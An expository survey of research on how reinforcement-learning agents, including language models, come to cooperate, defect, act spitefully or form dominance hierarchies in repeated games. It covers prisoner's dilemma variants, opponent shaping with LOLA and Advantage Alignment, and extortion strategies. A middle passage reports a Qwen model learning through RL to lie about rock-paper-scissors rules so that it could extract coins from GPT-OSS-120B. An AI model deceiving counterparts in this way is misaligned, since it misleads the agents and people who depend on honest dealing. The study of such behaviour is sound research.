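Unlike these simple learners, language models do not start from random play. They have learned from human text and from training meant to make them helpful, and they often cooperate without any reward for it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this tendency to cooperate survives ordinary reinforcement learning.

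Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, to play ten-round games against copies of themselves. Each player's reward was its own score. One of the three games was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not simply recall advice about it.

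In another game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and the players value at least one type differently. Both therefore do better over time if each item goes to whoever values it more.

The last game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends a message, and then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their requests.

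If both players ask for all ten, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the low-value player asks for nothing, the other gets 100, and the players average 50 each as the roles change. When the low-value player asks for everything instead, it gains 5 and the other player loses 50.

Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first scored above the level of mutual defection, then drifted down to it. In the other two games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even the items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told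 each other honestly which hand they held but still asked for all the coins.

Impatience does not explain these results. The discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.9, well above the 0.5 at which permanent retaliation starts to deter defection in a game without a fixed end. A known last round can undermine cooperation, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. Training agents against earlier copies of themselves as well as the current one didn't help either, and they still averaged 1.0 a round in the prisoner's dilemma.

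For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen models on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split, then paired these models with the self-interested ones. The table shows the row player's average score per round.

| | Other trained on own reward | Other trained on joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on own reward** | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| **Trained on joint reward** | 17.5 | 49.9 |

Two jointly rewarded agents came within 0.1 of the maximum. But a self-interested agent did better than a jointly rewarded one against either kind of opponent, by 0.7 against a cooperator and by 10 against another self-interested agent. If these were the only two types in a population, selection would favour the self-interested agents at any mixture. Neither type is a retaliator, however, so this comparison doesn't test whether retaliators could hold their own. (Piche and colleagues did obtain agents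 that retaliate, with a modified training method called Advantage Alignment.)

They also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed and set to reason only briefly. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept growing.

The Qwen model sometimes lied about the rules. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the Qwen model held scissors, the Qwen model would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its reasoning dealt with arithmetic rather than whether its opponent might be deceiving it. Piche and colleagues saw similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, in a single run.

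The two experiments suggest that the agents learned deception only when it increased their reward. A lie gains nothing against a copy that asks for every coin regardless, but it can win coins from an opponent that concedes them when it believes the other player values them more. Reinforcement learning found such a lie without any instruction to deceive. The result is weaker evidence of how well models resist deception in general, because GPT-OSS-120B had little room to reason and could not learn from its losses. More reasoning might have exposed a false claim about rock-paper-scissors.

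### Selection by rank can reward spite

A self-interested agent in Trust-and-Split takes coins because they raise its own score. The opponent's loss brings it no reward. Piche and colleagues used a training algorithm that compares an agent's score with what the same agent earned in other games that began with the same random deal, rather than with the opponent's score.

Selection by rank gives agents a reason to harm each other. Suppose a population has n agents, and an agent's chance of being copied depends on how far its score is above the average of its n − 1 rivals. It can pay c to lower one rival's score by b. Its own score falls by c and the rivals' average falls by b/(n − 1), so its standing improves when

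b/(n − 1) > c.

Suppose harming a rival lowers that rival's reward by b = 4 and the agent's own by c = 1. Against a single rival, the agent's relative standing improves by 3. Against three rivals, it still improves, because their average falls by 1.33, more than the agent loses. Against five, it worsens, because their average falls by only 0.8.

In biology, spite means harming oneself in order to harm another more. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes how Morgan and Steiglitz modelled it in 2003. Standard replicator equations rule out spite, because harming one member of a very large population does not change the average payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz changed the equations so that a strategy's growth depends on what it earns in each meeting minus what its opponent earns.

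In the hawk-dove game, this change removes the usual 40% limit on the share of hawks. With V = 4 and C = 10, a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 more than the dove. Two hawks that meet get −3 each, so the difference between them is 0 and the harm from fighting no longer affects the calculation. Hawks therefore increase relative to doves at any mix of the two, until only hawks are left, each averaging −3.

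Retaliators do not deter a hawk that is scored on the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's. When the two fight, each gets −3, so the difference is zero. Retaliation deters only if the attacker's losses lower its score, and under this scoring they do so only when they exceed the opponent's. A developer who rewards agents for their lead over their opponents may therefore remove deterrence altogether.

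*Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) points out that scoring players by the difference between their payoffs turns any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum game, since one player's lead is the other's deficit. Small populations can create the same incentive to harm rivals without this scoring rule. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) credits the economist Schaffer with showing in the late 1980s that actions that meet his definition of evolutionary stability in a finite population correspond to equilibria of the game scored by differences.

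Some biologists would call this selfishness rather than spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that an animal in a small population is being selfish when it harms others indiscriminately and benefits from the reduced competition. The same holds for an AI agent that lowers its score in the game but raises its chance of being copied, though the harm to the other agent is the same whichever term is used.

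Population-based training has this form only under certain conditions. In the original version, the members did not play each other, so ranking them did not reward harm. Harm also goes unrewarded if the members play only against fixed opponents from outside the population, or if a member survives whenever its own score passes a fixed threshold.

The incentive appears when agents in a population play each other and their relative scores decide which survive. It is strongest when the procedure compares two agents that have just played each other and replaces the lower scorer with a copy of the higher. If selection instead depends on an agent's lead over the population average, the incentive weakens as the population grows.

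Under a fixed cutoff, though, an agent can survive by harming a single rival, whatever the size of the population. Suppose the procedure replaces the bottom 20%, and an agent with 50 points is at the top of that group, just below a rival with 52. If the agent gives up 1 point to lower the rival's score by 4, they finish with 49 and 48, and the rival is replaced instead. But the agent has to harm the right rival, and agents that meet at random and don't know the ranking could do so only by luck.

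Spite can also arise in large populations when agents treat their own kind better than others. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) simulated the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. They counted a player as spiteful if it offered little but demanded a lot. Some players made better offers to players like themselves and worse offers to the rest. When this bias passed a threshold, the share of spiteful players jumped, and the jump was clearer in larger populations.

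These results concern fixed strategies that spread or die out. A trained agent would first have to discover a harmful action, and its reward within each game would discourage that action if it lowered the agent's own score. Selection between agents would then have to outweigh the effect of that reward.

### From greedy moves to aggressive dispositions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the possibility that competitive training produces lasting dispositions, meaning traits that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal it has. This would be more serious than defection in one game, which might not carry over to the next. Evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression, deception and spite towards outsiders in humans because these traits helped in conflicts. Similar pressure could make AI agents vengeful, aggressive or deceptive if developers select them for outperforming others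 or train them on opposed aims, such as control of a limited resource.

Most of this is analogy. The report words it cautiously, using "plausible" for the human case and "could" for AI, and supports it mainly with work on evolution and models of relative performance. The best evidence from trained agents concerns deception. The report cites an experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. The lies in Trust-and-Split are a similar case. But in both cases the agents learned tactics for a particular game, and neither case shows that an agent became more deceptive elsewhere. The report says it is still an open question whether the effects of competitive training persist after further training or carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

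The comparison with evolution also fits some kinds of selection better than others. According to the report itself, adjusting a model's weights resembles the development of a single organism, while natural selection is more like developers and users choosing which models to keep. The human analogy therefore applies better to a market where developers and users drop models that bargain poorly than to a training run like those of Piche and colleagues.

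Evolution also favoured restraint. The strategies that did well in Axelrod's tournaments and in the 1973 animal model punished attackers but were otherwise peaceful. The report acknowledges that willingness to punish defectors often sustains cooperation, but considers vengefulness a crude way to achieve this.

In a selection experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language model agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. The agents passed on strategies, so this is not evidence about training a model's weights. The results do suggest that the starting model matters as much as the competition, since cooperation declined among GPT-4 agents but not among Claude agents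 under the same selection procedure.

### Greed is not yet attack

Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma shows a lack of restraint, but it isn't necessarily escalation. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained had no way to injure or disable an opponent. They could have made threats in their Trust-and-Split messages, but they could have backed them up only by demanding more coins. Once both players asked for all ten, neither could make the conflict any worse. The agents became as greedy as the rules allowed, but that doesn't show whether they would have attacked first or answered an attack with a harsher one.

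The gradient argument also applies to some attacks. If disabling an opponent brought an immediate gain and the opponent could not respond, a naive learner would drift towards it, just as it drifts towards defection. The argument applies much less to threats, wars or building up arms, where an agent has to accept a loss now for an uncertain gain later. A naive learner may never discover such strategies, for the same reason that it seldom discovers tit for tat.

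Selfish learning may also do worse over longer periods. McAvoy and colleagues had a selfish learning rule compete with a rule for raising the pair's total payoff and keeping the two payoffs close. Selfish learning won when learning rules changed at about the same pace as strategies. When learning rules changed more slowly, selection acted on long-run payoffs, so the other rule could invade and selfish learning was no longer stable. A developer who compares algorithms only by their early results might therefore keep one that does badly in the long run.

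Whether a selfish learner becomes aggressive depends on the payoffs. The same learner that always ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma will back down in the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 if its opponent plays hawk more than 40% of the time.

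## The case that the game decides: prizes, costs and scarcity

On the third view, training teaches agents whatever earns reward in the game they play. A learner that defects in the prisoner's dilemma but backs down in the hawk-dove game may have no leaning towards either restraint or aggression. Predicting how agents will treat each other then requires knowing how large the prize is, who is harmed by a fight and whether there is enough for everyone.

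### Opposed interests, shared interests and the games in between

The view is plainly right at two extremes. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an agent gains nothing from restraint. A simulated crisis in which a language model has to defeat its rival is close to this case. At the other extreme, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent that harms a teammate normally lowers its own reward too.

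Agents with a shared reward can still get in each other's way. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a central planner can treat such a game as a problem for one agent, but agents that learn separately cannot. Several joint plans may be equally good, and each agent has to guess which one the others will follow. Two robots that meet in a corridor may both move to the same side and collide, even though neither gains from it.

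The dispute is about the games in between. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma earns its own payoff plus λ times the other player's. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary game, at λ = 1 the players share one reward, and at λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 3λ and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better when λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5λ and defecting earns 1 + λ, so cooperating is better when λ is above 1/4.

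| λ | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/4** | Defect | Defect |
| **Between 1/4 and 2/3** | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Above 2/3** | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the middle range, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the hawk-dove game. A developer could therefore move the same learner from mutual defection to unequal roles, and then to cooperation, by changing one number in the reward.

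### The folk theorem

Payoffs do much less to determine how players behave when the same players meet repeatedly. The folk theorem explains why. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a standard statement and proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Every player has a floor, the lowest average payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In a game without a fixed end, any feasible set of average payoffs that puts every player above its floor can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough.

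The proof extends the basic calculation of deterrence to any agreed pattern of play. If a player departs from the pattern, the others keep its payoff at its floor forever, so a patient player would lose more than it could gain by departing.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such pattern, but others are less attractive. Suppose two players alternate between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which only the first player defects. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. If any departure leads to permanent mutual defection, the second player would get only 1 a round by refusing to follow this pattern. With a discount factor of 0.85 or more, neither player gains by departing from it, so the threat of retaliation lets the first player keep exploiting the second.

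Even pointless fighting can be part of an equilibrium. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, a player facing a permanent hawk can do no better than yield and score 0. Two players that repeatedly share the prize twice and then fight once average (2 + 2 − 3)/3, or a third of a point per round, which is still above 0. If a player that skips a fight or attacks out of turn must yield forever afterwards, then at a discount factor of 0.95 both players do best to keep to the schedule, including the fights.

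Learning does not necessarily eliminate such equilibria. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that remember a limited number of past rounds and learn independently, by Q-learning or by methods such as following the gradient. It proves that, for almost any combination of payoffs that the folk theorem allows, such agents can learn an equilibrium with payoffs close to that combination, with high probability, if they start near enough to the equilibrium.

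The proof covers only what happens near an equilibrium, not how often agents that start from random play would get there. Most of the random pairs that McAvoy and colleagues simulated ended in mutual defection. Theory allows many outcomes in repeated games, and only experiments can show which ones training tends to reach.

### Scarce apples and absent rivals

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of how scarcity affects aggression. In its Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

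The agents were naive learners that used deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the rewards. Leibo and colleagues trained them for 40 million steps in versions of the game with different regrowth and removal times. They measured how often the agents fired while both were in play, but do not state how many training runs each version had. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or hits removed a rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When firing rates changed later, they almost always rose.

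A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose an agent collects *a* apples per step when alone and *s* per step when its rival is present, and needs *k* steps to remove the rival for *T* steps. By attacking, the agent gains T(a − s) apples while the rival is gone and gives up about ks apples during the attack. With a = 0.2, s = 0.1, k = 10 and T = 25, it gains 2.5 apples and gives up 1. But if apples grow back faster than a single agent can pick them, *a* equals *s*, and the agent gains nothing by removing the rival, however long the rival is gone.

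Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "cost of conflict", but it falls on the victim. This matters for any claim that more harmful fights discourage fighting. In the hawk-dove game, more harmful injuries make hawks rarer because a hawk may itself be injured. In Gathering, a longer removal time made agents more aggressive because it gave the attacker more time without competition.

Agents in Gathering could retaliate, because a removed agent always came back, but retaliation did not stop the aggression. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, which gave each of them some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival got no time alone with them. Leibo and colleagues recorded the scores of paired aggressive and peaceful agents and found that most versions of the game that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

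In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents chased a prey, and both earned a reward if they were near it when one of them caught it. The larger the bonus for a joint capture, the more often the agents hunted together.

### Agents that learn to yield

A hawk can emerge even where agents have nothing to fight over. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents with deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a small penalty for each step and a large one for colliding with the other agent. The agents started face to face in one layout, and their paths crossed at right angles in the other.

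In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight while the other learned to step aside or wait, although both could have swerved slightly and shared the small loss. The agent that happened to find the reward first took the direct path, and its partner adapted. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliably this happens.

Their explanation is that the agents were in effect playing the hawk-dove game. An agent does best by going straight while the other gives way, slightly worse by giving way itself, and worst in a collision. Once one agent is going straight and the other is giving way, neither gains by changing its own behaviour. The hawk in this experiment is "aggressive" only in that it does not give way, and it gains nothing from harming the other agent.

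In larger groups, the same process can produce a pecking order. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents on a version of the hawk-dove game called Chicken Coop. The agents met in random pairs, and each saw only which agent it was facing. A hawk that met a dove earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. Every agent had its own neural network and learned by a standard algorithm, with no reward for rank.

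The researchers measured how often each agent played hawk against each of the others. They counted one agent as dominant if its rate was more than 55 percentage points above its partner's. The populations settled into stable hierarchies, in which agents mostly played hawk against those below them and dove against those above. Across the 300 populations there were 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The payoffs were the same for every agent, so chance determined which agents ranked highest.

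The hierarchy depended on agents recognizing each other. Rachum and colleagues sometimes showed agents a random identity in place of the opponent's real one, testing ten populations at each of eleven levels of accuracy. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

With these payoffs, most agents gain from a hierarchy. If agents could not recognise each other, the evolutionary equilibrium would be 5/13 hawks, about 38%, and every agent would average −0.77. In a hierarchy without cycles, a pair earns 5 − 2 = 3 at each meeting, an average of 1.5 per agent. The lowest-ranked agent loses 2 every time, but all the others do better than −0.77.

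However, the experiment was not a fair test of equal sharing. Two doves earn nothing in Chicken Coop, so a hawk and a dove together earn more than two doves do. In the version with V = 4 and C = 10, by contrast, both pairs would earn 4 in total. The agents also could not see their opponents' past moves, so they could not learn to share with those that shared and fight those that attacked. Hierarchy was one of the few ways they could avoid fights in this set-up.

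A hierarchy can persist after most of its members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into groups of untrained ones, using ten original populations and 30 repetitions for each. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships that formed among the newcomers matched those in the original population 80% of the time in the median case, compared with about 50% by chance. The experienced agents played hawk against newcomers in the positions they were used to dominating, so those newcomers lost 10 whenever they challenged them.

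### Paying a rival to stay away

Agents can also avoid conflict by giving something up. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents to forage for two kinds of food, fruits and greens, on opposite sides of a grid. An agent earned 1 point per step while it had both to eat and 0.1 while it had only one. The days were too short to collect both kinds, and at night agents lost up to 10 points per step if they strayed from a campfire. Agents could pick up and put down food, but the game had no action for fighting or punishing.

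In four of the first five runs, the agents formed two pairs and learned to trade beside the fire. Each partner put down half a unit of food, and the two then swapped places to collect each other's food. When Garbus and Pollack took control of an agent and tried to cheat its partner, the partner withdrew its offer every time.

In the fifth run, however, one agent gathered both foods for itself, two others shared a patch of fruit, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. The agent with the greens put some down by the fire and walked away. While one of the fruit gatherers went to collect them, the agent with the greens traded undisturbed with the other. This happened in every evaluation of the finished agents.

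To test whether the gift mattered, Garbus and Pollack took control of the agent with the greens and withheld the gift. The rival then moved into the squares the traders needed and reached a piece of fruit before the intended recipient. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other. The researchers compare it to tolerated theft among animals, where an owner lets others take food that isn't worth defending.

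Withholding the gift in one run showed that the gift kept the rival away, but it does not establish why. The rival may have learned to disrupt trades because disruption brought gifts, or it may have gone after the nearest loose food, in which case the gift was a decoy.

The environment affected trade in general. Garbus and Pollack ran five more trials with a weaker night penalty and five with none. In both sets the agents traded less than under the full penalty, and without any penalty they seldom gave food in return for food. They also earned less overall. Under the weaker penalty, they stayed out longer at night and lost more in total to the night penalty than agents under the full penalty.

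### Peace without mutual deterrence

In Gathering with plentiful apples, an attack would bring no benefit. In the Trading Game, one agent gives away food to protect a more valuable exchange. Mutual fear of retaliation does not explain the agents' behavior in any of these cases.

Deterrence in Chicken Coop works in only one direction. A low-ranked agent that challenges a dominant one can expect to lose 10 instead of 2, so it yields. Nothing deters the dominant agent, which plays hawk and takes 5 from its subordinate at almost every meeting. An observer who counted only fights would call this population peaceful despite the exploitation.

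These kinds of peace should also break down for different reasons. Agents that live quietly among plentiful apples may start firing when apples run short. If a dominant agent lost the ability to fight, its subordinates would gain by attacking it as soon as they found out. Disarming a subordinate would change little, since it already yields. An agent that pays a rival to stay away remains at peace only while the payment is smaller than the loss the disruption would cause. If the rival disrupts because it gets paid to stay away, further training could make it more disruptive.

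### Why payoffs are not the whole explanation

The outcome depends on the agents as well as the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues kept the game fixed and changed the agents, and the behaviour changed. In Gathering, more patient agents, with a higher discount factor, were more aggressive. This is the reverse of the usual argument about deterrence, in which patience favours restraint. An attack in Gathering takes time now and brings extra apples later, so a patient agent values it more highly.

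A defender of the view could count the discount factor as part of the game, because it determines what future rewards are worth, but that reasoning does not cover two other changes. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to better dodging. Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. On this account, greater capability helps agents learn the more complex behaviour, so it can increase either aggression or cooperation.

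Chance also plays a part. Across Garbus and Pollack's three mixes of food, gifts to a rival emerged in 4 of 15 runs, and the other 11 ended in ordinary trade between pairs. In Chicken Coop, the payoffs can explain why a hierarchy forms but not which agent leads it. The hierarchy's stability also depended on how fast the agents learned. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents held a rank for a time and then moved to another.

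The way agents explore can also favour one equilibrium over another. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) analyse players that form beliefs about each other's strategies, respond to those beliefs and test them against what they observe. A player whose belief fails draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes sometimes draws a new one too, but less often the higher the payoff it expects. The probability is ξ^f(v), where v is the expected payoff, f is an increasing function and ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01 and f(v) = v, a player that expects a payoff of 1 draws a new belief 1% of the time, and a player that expects 2 does so 0.01% of the time.

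The player with the least to lose is therefore the most likely to upset an arrangement. Wang and Wu prove that as exploration and testing errors become rare, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. If everyone uses the same f, such a rule would favour mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which gives each player 3, over the exploitative pattern that gives one player 4 and the other 1.5. A designer could tilt the outcome towards one player by giving the players different functions, without changing any payoffs. The proof applies to a learning rule that Wang and Wu designed, not to the algorithms in the experiments above.

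They also show that restraint between competitors can harm everyone else. Firms that learn in this way how much to produce always end up colluding if they are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other well enough. Their profits exceed the competitive level and can approach monopoly profits if the firms are alike.

The outcome also depends on what an agent assumes about how its opponents learn. Bouteiller and colleagues found that agents that anticipate each other's changes can learn to cooperate in a game where naive learners mostly do not.

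## Whom the agents train against, and whether they anticipate each other's learning

Training in the prisoner's dilemma can end in steady cooperation or permanent defection with the same payoffs, depending on how the players learn and whom they practise against. Two naive learners that practise only against each other usually end up defecting. Researchers have changed this result by making agents anticipate how their opponents will learn and by training them against a wider mix of opponents.

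### LOLA and the opponent's next step

Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how an agent's own play changes what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with a method called LOLA. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA learner assumes its opponent is about to take one naive learning step, and changes its own policy in the direction that would raise its own reward after that step.

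Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected rewards. The first player moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where η is the size of the opponent's step. The part before the plus sign is the naive gradient. In the correction that follows it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the first player gains from a change in the opponent's policy, and the last factor is how much the first player can redirect the opponent's learning by changing its own policy.

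Anticipation alone doesn't produce cooperation. In the earlier example of two players without memory, who cooperate with probabilities p and q and receive payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player's payoff rises at a rate of 4 − p as q rises. But the opponent's gradient, −(1 + p), falls as p rises. LOLA's correction is therefore −η(4 − p), so a LOLA learner would start defecting even sooner than a naive one.

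This changes when players can remember the last round, as they could in an experiment by Foerster and colleagues. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose a player is more likely to cooperate after its opponent has cooperated than after it has defected, by a margin d. An opponent that cooperates loses 1 now and gains an average of 2d in the next round. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.96, the gain outweighs the loss when d is above 0.52. A LOLA learner benefits from increasing d, which is 1 in tit for tat, because a larger d turns the opponent's learning towards cooperation.

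In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit for tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 a round. Naive learners played it with a probability of 20.8% and averaged −1.98, almost the payoff for constant defection. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA learners still averaged −1.17.

Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows the row player's average reward.

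| | Other is naive | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA does better than naive learning against both naive learners and other LOLA learners, so even a developer who cares only about their own agent's score has a reason to adopt it. A version that assumes the opponent is also using LOLA earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA earned. In this game, at least, agents gained nothing from the extra level of anticipation. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

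A practical limit of LOLA is that, in its basic form, an agent needs to know its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested it without this knowledge in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

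LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Larger groups may be harder still. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a reputation-based method produced clearly more cooperation in a group of ten than LOLA and another shaping method did.

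### Advantage Alignment in language models

LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation and which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It uses the advantage of a move, which is how much better the move turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation.

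Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

Here A₂(t) is the move's advantage for the opponent, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. S(t) is a running total of how well the agent has done, with recent rounds counting most. The agent gets credit for moves that help the opponent when S(t) is positive, and for moves that hurt the opponent when it is negative.

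Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that only the last round matters. Suppose also that defecting has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and −3 for the opponent, while cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 3 for the opponent. If the opponent has just exploited the agent, giving it an advantage of −2, then S is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8 and the multiplier βγS is −0.81. Defecting gets a credit of 0.5 + 2.43 = 2.93 and cooperating gets −2.93. If the last round instead gave the agent an advantage of 2, the multiplier is 0.81, so cooperating gets 1.93 and defecting gets −1.93. The agent learns to cooperate after a good round and defect after being exploited, without an explicit rule to play tit for tat.

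The method needs the opponent's advantages as well as the agent's own during training, but the finished model does not. Duque and colleagues' result also covers larger groups, for which the formula has an added term for each of the other agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the full formula.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators. It lost only the first round to a permanent defector, then retaliated. In Split No-Comm, where players divide items without talking, two such agents averaged 109.8 points each, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy player, the trained agent scored 82.0 and its opponent 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator would have lost by 68.3 to 141.7.

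However, the agents showed restraint mainly toward opponents that would retaliate. Against an unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm, they scored 134 while it scored 102.7.

Piche and colleagues also froze a trained agent and trained a naive learner against it in Trust-and-Split. The naive learner had exploited GPT-OSS-120B in this game, but against the trained agent it learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer increased its reward. The training method was the same in both cases, and only the fixed opponent's responses differed.

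The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the average score per round over three training runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without past selves as opponents** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without comparing games with the same random deal** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
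| **Without the added term (β = 0)** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only removing the added term led to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing it lowered the score from nearly the payoff for full cooperation to exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

Even the full method was unreliable. Piche and colleagues report that two of eight runs turned greedy. The training curves show two such runs in each of the two negotiation games and one unstable run in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for training drifted away from those of the text the model had produced, and the model often stopped following the required format. At least part of the failure was therefore a breakdown in training rather than something the model learned about how to treat opponents.

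The method also failed on Olmo 3, another language model with 7 billion parameters. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down, and the outputs became malformed after roughly 400 steps. This doesn't show that Olmo learned greed, but it leaves the positive results confined to a single model family. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, left the original version for small networks out of a tournament because their test did not reproduce its published results.

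A strong added term can also be harmful. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. An agent that has done badly therefore gets credit for hurting its opponent. A method that teaches measured retaliation could presumably teach mutual harm if a developer set β too high.

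### Extortion

An agent that can shape its opponent's learning will not necessarily use that ability to promote fair cooperation. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extorting player makes its own surplus over the mutual-defection payoff a set multiple of the opponent's surplus, whatever the opponent does.

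With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3, one strategy that achieves this always defects after the opponent defects. After the opponent cooperates, it cooperates with probability 9/13 if it also cooperated in that round, and 7/13 if it defected. If the opponent always cooperates, the share x of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates satisfies x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11.

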